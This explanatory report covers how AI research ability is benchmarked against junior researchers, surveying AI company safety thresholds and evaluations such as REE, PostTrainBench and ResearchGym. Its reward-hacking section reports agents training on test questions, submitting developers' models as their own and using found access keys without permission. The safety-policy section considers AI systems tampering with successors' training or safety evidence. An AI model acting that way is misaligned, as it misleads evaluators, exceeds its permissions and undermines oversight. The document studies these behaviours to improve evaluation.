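# How AI research ability is measured against that of junior researchers

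## What "research intern level" means and why it is tested

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. AI systems now do part of this work, and their developers and outside evaluators test how much they can do. Testers often state the result as a human level, such as "research intern" or "entry-level researcher". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern. The announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines the term as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

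This definition doesn't require a comparison with actual interns, so a company could meet it without giving a student and a model the same problem. To judge whether the label fits, we need to know what work AI researchers do from day to day and which parts of it junior researchers get.

### What AI research consists of

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks using O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs. Its entry for computer scientists is too vague to be much use here. The first task listed is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. The research group Epoch AI therefore drew up a list for AI R&D alone in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI has since used the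 six phases to sort what its researchers ask AI systems to do.

| Phase | What the work includes | An intern's usual share |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Almost none |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Details of an experiment that someone else proposed |
| Build | Code and datasets | A large share, in well-marked pieces |
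| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Starting and watching their own runs |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside research | A first pass over their own results |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Reports on their own work |

The last column is based on OpenAI's definition, under which someone else has already decided what the task is, because Epoch AI does not sort its tasks by seniority. The share of the work an intern could do also varies within a phase. For example, "Run" includes watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge, which an intern can do, but also keeping a large cluster of chips working, which few companies would leave to an intern.

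Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. OpenAI's definition of an intern fits around 3 or 4. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are its own opinions, and it built the task list from a literature review and brainstorming. The list is still the most detailed public account of the job AI systems would have to take over, and it shows that much of that job is beyond an intern.

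### Agents, scaffolds and two properties of tasks

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it do research, testers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run experiments and act on the results. For example, if a training run crashes overnight, an agent can open the log, find that the chip ran out of memory, reduce the amount of data the program handles at once and restart the run.

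The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and work routine. A simple scaffold might consist of a command line, a file for notes and an hourly message with the time remaining. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so a test score reflects both the model and its scaffold.

A verifiable task is one that a program can score quickly and without human judgment, such as fixing a faulty function so that it passes twenty hidden tests. An open-ended task, such as finding out why a model loses track of long documents and proposing a remedy, has no single right answer. The worker chooses the approach and can always do better, and someone who knows the field has to read the answer to score it.

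A task can have both properties. If the job is to train a small model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible, the method is wide open, but the result can be scored by timing it. Such tasks appeal to testers because they resemble research and are easy to mark, but they may not resemble research closely enough. Epoch AI warns of "streetlighting", or extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. In its example, giving a small, old language model some further training is different from coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

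### OpenAI's intern and researcher goals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the intern goal on a livestream in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave the same two dates. Pachocki described the later system as able to deliver larger research projects on its own.

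The two goals differ mainly in who frames the problem. An intern receives a well-defined task, whereas a researcher, in Pachocki's sense, has to find the tasks within a given project. OpenAI does not plan to remove people entirely even then, since it describes the 2028 system as working "under human supervision". For now, OpenAI wrote, people still choose the research goals, decide which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In Epoch AI's terms, people have kept the "Decide" phase and much of "Design".

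In its September 2026 post, OpenAI both defined an intern and judged that it had met its own definition. That judgment may still be correct, but a reader should look at the evidence rather than the label.

People at OpenAI also use "intern" more loosely. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that for most tasks the GPT-5.6 model would be a better choice than a human research intern. This is a different standard, based on how useful a model is to an experienced researcher who supplies whatever direction and judgment it lacks.

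### Why safety policies track research ability

Unlike other skilled work, AI R&D makes a product that can do more of the same work. If AI systems speed up AI research, the next systems arrive sooner, are better at research, and may speed it up further. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Many safety experts fear that it could set off an "intelligence explosion", which Fortune (2026) described as AI systems rapidly outrunning humanity's ability to control them. They worry that alignment, the work of making models follow human intentions and values, might not accelerate as much as everything else.

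OpenAI accepts much of this. It wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to full RSI, that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. It still favors going ahead, arguing that an automated researcher can also do safety research, and could help to solve alignment and build defenses against dangerous AI. Both sides expect AI to do a large part of the research soon, but they disagree about which kind of research will gain more from it.

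Another concern arises at a much lower level of ability. An AI system that works throughout an AI company has access to the code, data and tests used to develop its successors. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), considers the possibility that such a system could manipulate how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. Wide access, some capacity to act alone and some skill at concealment might be enough to do this, and a competent junior employee has all three.

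### Anthropic's entry-level threshold

In safety policies of this kind, the company sets a capability threshold in advance and commits to stronger precautions once a model reaches it. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI R&D. A model would cross it by either fully automating the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and of how efficiently algorithms use it. "Remote-only" limits the comparison to work that a person could do from home at a computer.

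In March 2025 Anthropic split the two conditions into separate thresholds. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to describe the most immediate risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. By February 10, 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it added in the policy's version history that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

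Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no entry-level threshold. The remaining one for AI R&D is far higher, and a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- Models could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

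In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate of progress, two such years fit into one, and effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. This is a much stronger condition than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. The July revision also specifies that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools contributed a great deal to research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were running out.

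Doing all the work of Anthropic's most junior researchers would no longer be enough for a model to cross a threshold in the policy. The company seems aware of this gap. It says that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding precautions, and that the present one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has never had a threshold at intern level. Version 2, published in April 2025, half a year before Altman's livestream, made AI self-improvement a separate category. OpenAI had previously treated it as part of "Model Autonomy", together with a model's ability to act alone for long periods and to copy itself. OpenAI separated it because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and might be impossible to undo.

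A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. That assistant is more senior than an intern, but the threshold measures how much a model helps researchers who keep their jobs, whereas Anthropic's old threshold was about replacing somebody. Without the fixed 2024 baseline, the bar would rise every time researchers got better tools. A model at this level triggers stricter security controls, and OpenAI regards it as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate.

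The upper threshold, "Critical", is fully automated AI R&D. The early sign is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The late sign is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, with each improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If a model reached this threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

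An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the red line comes too late, that OpenAI certifies the result itself, and that nobody could measure it, since "generational improvement" and "several months" have no working definitions. The objection about measurement is hard to answer. The critique also contrasts OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up with Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. That gap may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI counts from the pace of 2024, and if progress has already quickened since then, five times the old pace is less than five times the current one. The critique proposes a simpler rule of stopping when models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body.

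These thresholds may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The immediate cause was a model's hacking ability, which had come close to the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

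### Length, direction and judgment

The word "intern" covers three things that a test has to distinguish. The first is the length of the task. OpenAI's "few days" refers to the time a skilled person would need, though the agent may finish in an hour. The second is how much direction the agent needs, meaning how fully somebody has to specify the work beforehand and how often they have to step in. Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 mostly measures this. The third is research judgment, or taste, which is skill in choosing questions, designing decisive experiments and knowing when to change course.

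The three tend to grow together in people. A graduate student who can be left alone for a month has usually learned to tell a promising result from a dull one, so a job title is a fair summary of all three. There is no particular reason to expect this of an AI system. An agent might work through a list of 200 experiments for a week without help and without exercising any judgment. Looking at two curves and deciding to cancel a project might take a senior researcher only five minutes, but it requires a great deal of judgment. Epoch AI divided its list more finely around decisions like this, such as whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to make them.

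The two junior levels also differ in what they require. OpenAI's intern needs to handle certain tasks under a person's direction. Anthropic's old threshold required a model to "fully automate" the whole job of an entry-level researcher, with no person filling in the parts it did badly. A model could therefore qualify as OpenAI's intern and fall well short of Anthropic's old threshold.

The available evidence covers length, direction and judgment unevenly. Some of it comes from tasks scored by a program, tasks built from published papers, and timed attempts by people at the same work. Other evidence comes from experts' grades for whole research projects, and from hiring tests, staff surveys and a randomized trial that compare AI directly with people. The rest comes from records of AI use inside the laboratories.

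## Tasks in which an agent improves a score that a program checks

The simplest way to test an agent's research ability is to give it a working program, ask for a better one and measure the difference automatically. Evaluators don't have to read the agent's code to score it, so they can run a hundred such tasks in parallel and repeat them whenever a new model comes out. On some of these tests, agents now beat expert solutions most of the time. How meaningful these results are depends on decisions the evaluator made before the agent started.

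### How evaluators build such a task

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can find a better way to train a small language model. The evaluator would build the task roughly like this:

1. The evaluator writes a starter solution, a program that works but leaves room for improvement. In this example it is a training script that produces a model with a loss of 3.2. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better.
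2. The evaluator picks the metric, here the loss, and fixes whatever the agent may not change, such as the size of the model.
3. The evaluator sets a budget of time and computing power, perhaps 12 hours on one chip. Without a limit, an agent could lower the loss just by training for longer.
4. The agent gets some development data and may score its work on them as often as it likes. It changes the script, trains a model, looks at the development score and decides what to try next.
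5. When the time is up, the evaluator scores the agent's final script on a hidden test, with data that the agent has never seen.
6. The evaluator compares the result with a reference solution, an expert's answer to the same problem. Here the expert's script reaches a loss of 2.8.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) set the budget in dollars and made it cover both the agent's model and the programs it ran, so that no agent could look better only because it spent more. The reference against which an agent's score is compared can be an established method, a company's product, or the work of people who attempted the task for the comparison. Some benchmarks remove the contribution from a published paper and use that contribution as the reference.

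The hidden test is needed because development scores overstate an agent's performance. An agent that tries 200 versions of a script and keeps the one with the best development score is partly selecting for luck, and some versions may work only on the development data. In a study called AgentSWE, AI agents had to build other agents for 25 tasks. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) reports that systems scoring above 90 on the visible examples averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. Of the 50 attempts, 20 scored zero. The scores fell partly because some systems failed to run and others had adapted to the examples.

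### Putting results on a common scale

A loss of 2.7 on one task and an accuracy of 64% on another have no meaningful average. Evaluators therefore usually work out how far the agent got from the starter towards the reference:

score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

The starter scores 0, the reference scores 1, and anything above 1 beats the expert. For a loss, evaluators reverse both subtractions so that an improvement is a positive number. If the agent in the example gets the loss down to 2.7, its score is

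(3.2 − 2.7) / (3.2 − 2.8) = 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25

The agent has made 125% of the expert's improvement.

This number depends heavily on the starter. If the evaluator had written a much worse one, with a loss of 4.0, the same agent with the same final model would have scored 1.3 / 1.2, or about 1.08. With a starter at 2.82, almost as good as the expert's script, it would have scored 0.12 / 0.02 = 6. One score like that could dominate an average over twenty tasks. Some evaluators avoid this problem by counting the tasks on which the agent beat the reference, but then a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

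OpenRSI, a research project led by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and a laboratory at Amazon, is preparing tasks in which the agent starts from the human recipe. The formula would divide by zero because the starting score and the reference score are the same, so only improvement over the recipe counts. These tasks are harder than most because the agent gets no credit for matching the recipe.

### Time limits and repeated attempts

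Whether agents or humans score higher can depend on the time limit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the agents of 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks when time was short and worse when it was long. An evaluator could therefore have reported a win for either side by choosing the time limit.

More time helps agents too. *MLE-bench* (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent earns a medal if its entry would have earned one among the human entries. In 2024 the best agent won a medal in about one competition in six. In November 2026 the agent in *Pro² Agent* (2026) won medals in 70.7% of the competitions with 24 hours for each and in 76.0% with 48 hours. The difference is four competitions, and some of it may be luck because the agent was run only once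 at each time limit.

Progress within a run tends to come in jumps. *Infrathon* (2026) describes 25 tasks in speeding up the software that AI models run on, with budgets of 12 or 24 hours. In 51 of 150 runs, the agent set a new best score after at least a quarter of its budget had passed without improvement. Ending each run at its first long stall would have missed those gains. The reported score is the best valid hidden-test result from anywhere in the run. This is generous, because someone using the agent for real work has no hidden test to help them choose a solution. Srikanth and colleagues instead made the agent pick one solution itself.

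Repeating the whole task makes a larger difference. If an agent beats the reference on one attempt in five, the chance that at least one of eight attempts beats it is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of 26 long engineering tasks, gives both the average attempt and the best of eight:

| Model | Average score | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | 68.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | 58.3% |
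| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | 57.1% |

Opus 5.5's best score is higher than Fable 5.2's average score, so a reader who carelessly compared two announcements could rank the models wrongly. Cost also matters, since Astra cost four and a half times as much to run as Sol for a three-point lead that is well within the margin of error.

Reporting the best of eight attempts can be fair when a program can identify the best one, because a laboratory willing to pay for all eight can run them and keep only that one. The figure misleads when readers apply it to research in which nobody can easily tell good attempts from bad ones.

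### REE: agents against established expert solutions

The Research Entrance Exam, or *REE* (Xuan, 2026), applies this design well beyond AI, with 100 open-ended problems from 23 domains in five broad areas of science. Each problem comes from active research, and experts in its field reviewed it. The agent gets a working starter solution and up to 12 hours to improve it. The agent wins if its final code scores higher than an established expert solution under comparable conditions.

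Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert on 86 of the 100 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81. The other two models in the test, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7, won on 67 and 61, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). Claude won by more than five points on 72 problems. Each model had only one run per problem, and with 100 problems, chance alone can easily move a win rate near 85% by three or four points, so the gap between Claude and Sol is weak evidence that Claude is better. Their lead over Grok 4.7 is too large to attribute to chance.

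On average, both leading agents passed the expert solution within the first two hours, so the 12-hour limit rarely decided whether they won. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods, and few depended on a new idea. This is real research work. Good research engineers often borrow a technique that worked on a similar problem, fit it to their data and test it, and much published science is no more original.

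The 86% comes from comparing Claude's program with an established solution, so it does not mean that Claude is better than 86% of experts or that it would beat an expert 86% of the time. The established solution may have been developed for broader purposes than this one score, while the agent had 12 hours to tune its program to the metric. Comparable test conditions can remove differences in hardware, but not this difference in effort. An expert with the same time and development data might also have improved on the established solution, perhaps by a lot.

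### FrontierML: agents that have to choose their own metric

Six days before REE appeared, the startup Synthetic Sciences presented FrontierML, a test with apparently the opposite result. Agents attempt 25 machine learning research challenges and again have 12 hours for each. They work in a virtual laboratory with H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used to train AI models, and can search collections of papers and datasets. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that none of the five models reached the high-performance level on any challenge. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average normalized score of 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

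Opus 5.5 took both tests with the same time limit, so the contrast is not due to the model or the time allowed. But the tests differ in the feedback available to the agent. In REE, the agent can change its program, run it on the development data and see whether the change helped. In FrontierML, it has no direct access to the criteria for the final result, so it has to work out what to measure, build the measurement and decide how far to trust it. An agent that measures the wrong thing can spend most of its 12 hours improving something that does not count toward the result.

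But there are at least two other explanations. Some FrontierML challenges are much less settled than a typical scientific programming problem. In one, the agent has to train language models without backpropagation, the method by which almost all neural networks learn, and there may be no good established methods for it to combine. The targets also differ, because REE's references are solutions that somebody had already produced, whereas the makers of a new benchmark can set a "high-performance level" as high as they like. A fair test would be to run the same FrontierML challenges with the final metric visible and again with it hidden. Outsiders could try this on the 15 challenges that Synthetic Sciences has released with full records of what the agents did.

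If the missing metric is the main cause, the result is more relevant to research judgment than to intern-level ability. Deciding what to measure is a large part of designing a decisive experiment, and an intern's supervisor has usually already made that decision.

### PostTrainBench and the NanoGPT speedrun

*PostTrainBench* (2026) is closer to the daily work of an AI company. A language model that has had only its first round of training, called a base model, can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. The agent receives a small base model and has ten hours on a single H100 GPU to improve the model's score on a benchmark, such as a set of competition mathematics problems.

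The human baseline is the official version of each model, which its developer post-trained. In the paper, published in March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2% and the official versions averaged 51.1%. A developer has the advantage of far more computing power and months of work by a team, but its model has to be good at many tasks, while the agent only has to raise one score at a time. This helps to explain why one agent beat the official version of Google's Gemma-3-4B at function calling, which means sending correctly formatted requests to other software.

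Agents have since improved. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, gives an average of 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the base model Qwen3-4B, against 44.8% for the official version. The base model scored 4.5% before any post-training, so on the usual scale Sol reached

(36.5 − 4.5) / (44.8 − 4.5) = 0.79

It recovered about four fifths of the gain from the developer's post-training. The March averages covered more than one base model, so comparing the two sets of figures does not give a reliable rate of progress.

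The results also varied widely between tests. The model that Sol trained beat the official one at function calling (93.5% against 84.0%) and came within three points of it on difficult science questions. On ArenaHard, a set of demanding open-ended requests, it scored 13.6% against 49.2%. Ten hours seem to be enough to train a small model on tasks with a fixed format, but not to make it a good general assistant. The budget is also tiny by industry standards. A single run of one of OpenRSI's sample tasks needs between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours, up to about 2,000 times as much.

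The NanoGPT speedrun has a stronger human reference than most tests of this kind. It is a public contest, begun in 2024, to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. Participants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three through successive improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) gave an agent the code behind one record and measured how much of the speed-up to the next record it could recover. The agents of the time struggled, even with detailed hints about the next record-holder's changes.

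Those models are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current ones from the result. The design is still a useful check on REE, because the people behind a speedrun record were competing on exactly the metric that the program checks, rather than pursuing other goals.

### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

The experiments described so far compare agents with solutions people had already produced. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic instead had people and agents work on the same open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

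The metric, performance gap recovered, is another name for the normalized score described above. A student model that does no better than its weak teacher scores 0, and one that reaches its own full capability scores 1. The reference in the formula is therefore a ceiling, and the human result is below it. Two researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Anthropic reported that the agents then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

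The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder, each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared a forum and a server that scored their ideas. Together they worked for 800 hours. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours between them, so the agents had roughly seven times as long. The agents were also cheap, at $22 an hour including the cost of training models. The result does not show that an agent learns more from an hour of work than a person does, though a research manager might reasonably care more about the price than about equal hours.

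On two datasets that the agents had not worked on, the winning method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result in coding, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*. So the method worked beyond the data the agents were optimizing for, although much less well in coding. According to The Decoder's headline, the results then vanished in production. A method can be excellent for one pair of small models and useless for a large commercial one, and the agents' score did not reward them for finding out whether theirs had this limitation.

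Wen and colleagues conclude that automating "this kind of research" is already practical. The phrase is fair if it means research on a problem that already has a reliable score, which Anthropic's two researchers and their colleagues had built in this case.

### Building and improving AI systems

Testers have also begun to score larger pieces of AI engineering. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) consists of six tasks in which agents build a complete working system, and it compares their systems with strong human-built ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on all six, with an overall index of 1.25. The ten other agents averaged 0.60, and six of the 11 scored zero on inference (running a trained model efficiently). Even the best raw scores left a lot of room for improvement, so the human-built systems are not the best possible. The tasks are smaller than the work that recursive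 self-improvement would require.

Srikanth and colleagues, at the company Weco AI, tried a small version of that loop to improve the agent's own scaffold, leaving the underlying models unchanged. One agent proposed rewrites of the scaffold. The researchers' system tried each rewrite on a set of AI R&D tasks and kept it only if the average hidden-test score rose. Over eight days, the loop went through 99 proposals and accepted seven. The average rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a commercial agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

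Picking the best of 100 versions by score exaggerates the gain, as picking the best of eight attempts does. The researchers therefore ran the final version on four outside benchmarks that weren't used in the selection, and it matched or beat the staff's agent on all of them. Two further runs of the loop accepted two and four rewrites, so the first run's seven was better than typical. They also put a rewritten agent in charge of proposing the next rewrites. It found more improvements, but the results were too noisy, and the experiment too expensive to repeat, for them to say whether it was better at proposing rewrites than the staff's agent, as an intelligence explosion would require.

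### Skill at search and the work that has no score

An agent does much the same thing in all of these experiments. It repeatedly proposes a change, runs it, checks the score, and keeps or drops the change. Success takes persistence, wide knowledge of existing methods and enough engineering skill to make each attempt run, all of which current agents clearly have. AI companies have a great deal of such work, mostly in what Epoch AI calls the "Build" and "Run" phases, and junior researchers get a large share of it. These results are strong evidence that models can do an intern's well-defined tasks.

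These tasks are much weaker evidence about the parts of a researcher's job other than improving a score, because the evaluator does those parts before the agent starts. The evaluator chooses a problem, decides that it is worth a day of computing and finds a number that goes up when the work goes well. Many research questions have no such number. For example, a researcher who suspects that a popular method works for a different reason than most people assume has no score to maximize. A week spent showing that an idea fails may also be the most useful week of a project, even though it raises no score.

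A score also doesn't always show whether an improvement is worth having. In the training example, a script that lowers the loss to 2.7 but needs three times the memory would beat the reference, yet a senior researcher might still reject it. EconoTimes points out that REE leaves out any research that needs physical experiments, newly collected data or human judges. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* objects more broadly that narrow, verifiable tasks exclude open-ended research altogether. This goes a little too far if "open-ended" describes the method, since agents in REE and FrontierML could try any approach they liked. The objection is right if it describes the research question, because agents almost never get to choose it.

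### Reward hacking

Agents sometimes raise their score without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking. *PostTrainBench* documents several kinds. Some agents trained their model on the test questions. Others downloaded a version that the developer had already post-trained and submitted it instead of training their own. Some found access keys to paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. The developers' versions averaged 51.1%, so an agent that submitted them every time would have more than doubled the best agent's score of 23.2%.

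A hidden test catches only some reward hacking. If an agent has tailored its program to the visible examples, its score will drop on new data, and evaluators often measure reward hacking by looking for that gap. But if the agent downloaded a good model, the score will stay high on new data. To catch that, someone has to check where the model came from or read the record of the agent's actions. *Singularity-Bench* checks the agent's behavior during development as well as the finished system. Such checks take time and can miss things, which makes automatic scoring less appealing.

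When evaluators can foresee a shortcut, it takes less work to remove the opportunity for it. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, tested whether agents could discover the rules of a hidden simulator through experiments. In early runs, agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes tried to read previous attempts instead. A human scientist would be right to consult old notes, but doing so spoiled this test because the runs were no longer independent. ARIA then began to isolate each run from the others.

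Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on tasks that involve speeding up kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. The rate was 55% for their starting agent, 39% for the agent that Weco's staff built, and 32% for the final self-improved version. The self-improvement loop never selected for honesty on these tasks, but its designers kept the hidden scores from the agent at every step, which they think limits the pressure to cheat. Even a rate of 32% is too high to trust a score on such a task without examining it.

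Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs in which they catch the agent cheating, and this choice can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, which is its standard practice, 71 hours if it discarded those runs (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours), and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement of what the model could do.

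## Tasks built by removing the contribution from a published paper

Beating a reference solution means little if the solution is weak. Commissioning strong solutions is expensive, because an expert might need months for each problem and a useful test has dozens of problems. Published papers are a cheaper source of strong solutions. The research is already done, conference reviewers have judged it worth publishing, and the code is often free to download.

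To turn a paper into a task, an evaluator deletes the new method's code from the paper's repository but keeps the data, the scoring scripts and the baselines (the older methods used for comparison in the paper). The agent gets the incomplete repository and has to find a method that beats the baselines and, if possible, the deleted method. The baselines show where the field stood before the paper, and the deleted method shows how much a good team improved on that.

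*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) includes one such task, built from a paper on using knowledge of materials science in tokenization, the step that cuts a text into pieces before a language model processes it. The agent gets the datasets, the existing tokenizers, their scores on 12 sub-tasks and a results table with blanks for its own method, but not the paper's idea.

### What the design assumes

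Only some papers are suitable. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 prominent papers from four conferences in 2025. They dropped surveys, theory and analysis papers, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed a large GPU. This left 90, from which they chose five by hand. Like other program-scored tasks, these cover only research that improves a number, and the original paper's authors have already chosen that number. The agent can also guess from the blanks in the table that an improvement exists, an advantage those authors lacked.

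The evaluator also has to compare the agent's result fairly with the authors'. *NatureBench* (2026), which uses papers from the Nature family of journals, sets the best result reported in each paper as the score to match or beat. Part of an agent's lead could then come from a larger computing budget or a slightly different test. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), where agents try to improve an algorithm that is still in the repository, the evaluators instead rerun the original algorithm with the same hardware, time limit and scoring program as the agent's version. This takes more computing power, but any difference in the score comes from the code.

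Finally, the agent must not already know the answer. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the answer is public.

### Replication benchmarks

In earlier tests built from papers, the agent knew what the authors had done and had to get the same results. CORE-Bench, from 2024, starts from the authors' own repositories, so much of the work is getting existing code to run. PaperBench, from 2025, is harder because the agent has to write all the code itself, working from a machine learning paper and clarifications from its authors. It can browse the internet but not consult the authors' code or other replications, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). Graders then mark the result against a rubric of specific conditions that the authors helped to shape. Garikaparthi and colleagues put the cost at about $4 for a CORE-Bench task and $466 for a PaperBench task.

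Evaluators still build tests of this kind, such as *RECLAIM* (2026), in which an agent has to reproduce the central result of each of 100 papers to within a stated tolerance. An audit checks how the agent got each result, because the agent could otherwise copy it from the paper.

Replicating a paper is close to what a supervisor might ask an intern to do. Removing the paper's contribution means the agent must also find the idea. This tests more of a researcher's job but makes failures harder to interpret, because an agent that had no good idea can get the same score as one that had a good idea but couldn't make it work.

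### ResearchGym: a large gap between best and typical runs

The five papers in ResearchGym were all orals, spotlights or highlights, distinctions that conferences give to a small share of the papers they accept. Together they provide 39 sub-tasks, usually different datasets or settings for the same method. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 three times on each paper. Each run had one GPU, 12 hours and $10 to spend on the model, and the agent could call the grader at any time.

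The agent beat the strongest baseline on the main sub-task in one of the 15 runs. On average, it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent much of the extra time on retries and the results did not improve.

The successful run was on a paper about explaining the predictions that a model makes from a time series, such as a patient's heart rate over a day. The main sub-task has two metrics. On one, the agent scored 0.589 and the authors' method 0.463. On the other, the agent scored 0.525, below both the authors' method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). On average, the agent's scores were 1.07 times those of the authors' method, which is impressive for a run of this length, although the agent did better on only one metric.

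Typical runs were far worse than the best ones. As a fraction of the authors' score, the agent averaged 0.39 over all runs and 0.76 counting only the best of the three runs on each task. The gap was especially wide in continual learning, where a model has to learn new categories without forgetting the old ones. The best run there reached 80% accuracy, while the average was 31%. The average is the more relevant figure for a supervisor who wants to hand over a task and come back the next day.

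These fractions make even the best runs look better than they were. In continual learning, the best run reached 94% of the authors' score, but the agent would have reached about 99% by submitting the strongest baseline unchanged, which was already in its repository.

The researchers then tested whether the agent's problem was finding ideas or carrying them out. They ran it again with a short description of the deleted method's core idea, without any code, and it still did not beat the baselines. In a reinforcement learning task, where a model learns by trial and error, the agent understood the idea and wrote a sensible plan. But its program generated none of the artificial experience the method depends on, and it scored 71, compared with 4,102 for the authors' method. In the same run, the agent sent more than 55 messages to check on a training job without noticing that the job had stalled.

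Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas. That seems right for the reinforcement learning task, but the hint helped on the materials task, where the agent reached 0.83 of the authors' score with it and averaged 0.17 without it. The agent's own ideas were also narrow. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, it kept combining the same two known techniques under different names.

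These results are for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and is now more than a year old. ResearchGym also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, and found a similar gap between what they could sometimes do and what they did reliably. Its description of how agents fail is now more useful than its success rate.

### FrontierCS 2: agents against the authors' own code

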